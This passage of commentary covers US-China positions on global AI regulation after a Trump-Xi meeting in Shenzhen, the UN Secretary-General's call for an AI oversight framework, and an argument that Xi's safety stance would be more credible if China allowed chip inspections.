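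Trump and Xi remain divided over wider AI rules. At Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Four days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on all countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026).

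Xi gives up little by taking this position while China is behind, because a slowdown hurts the leading country more than one that is catching up. His position would be more convincing if he offered to let inspectors count China's chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
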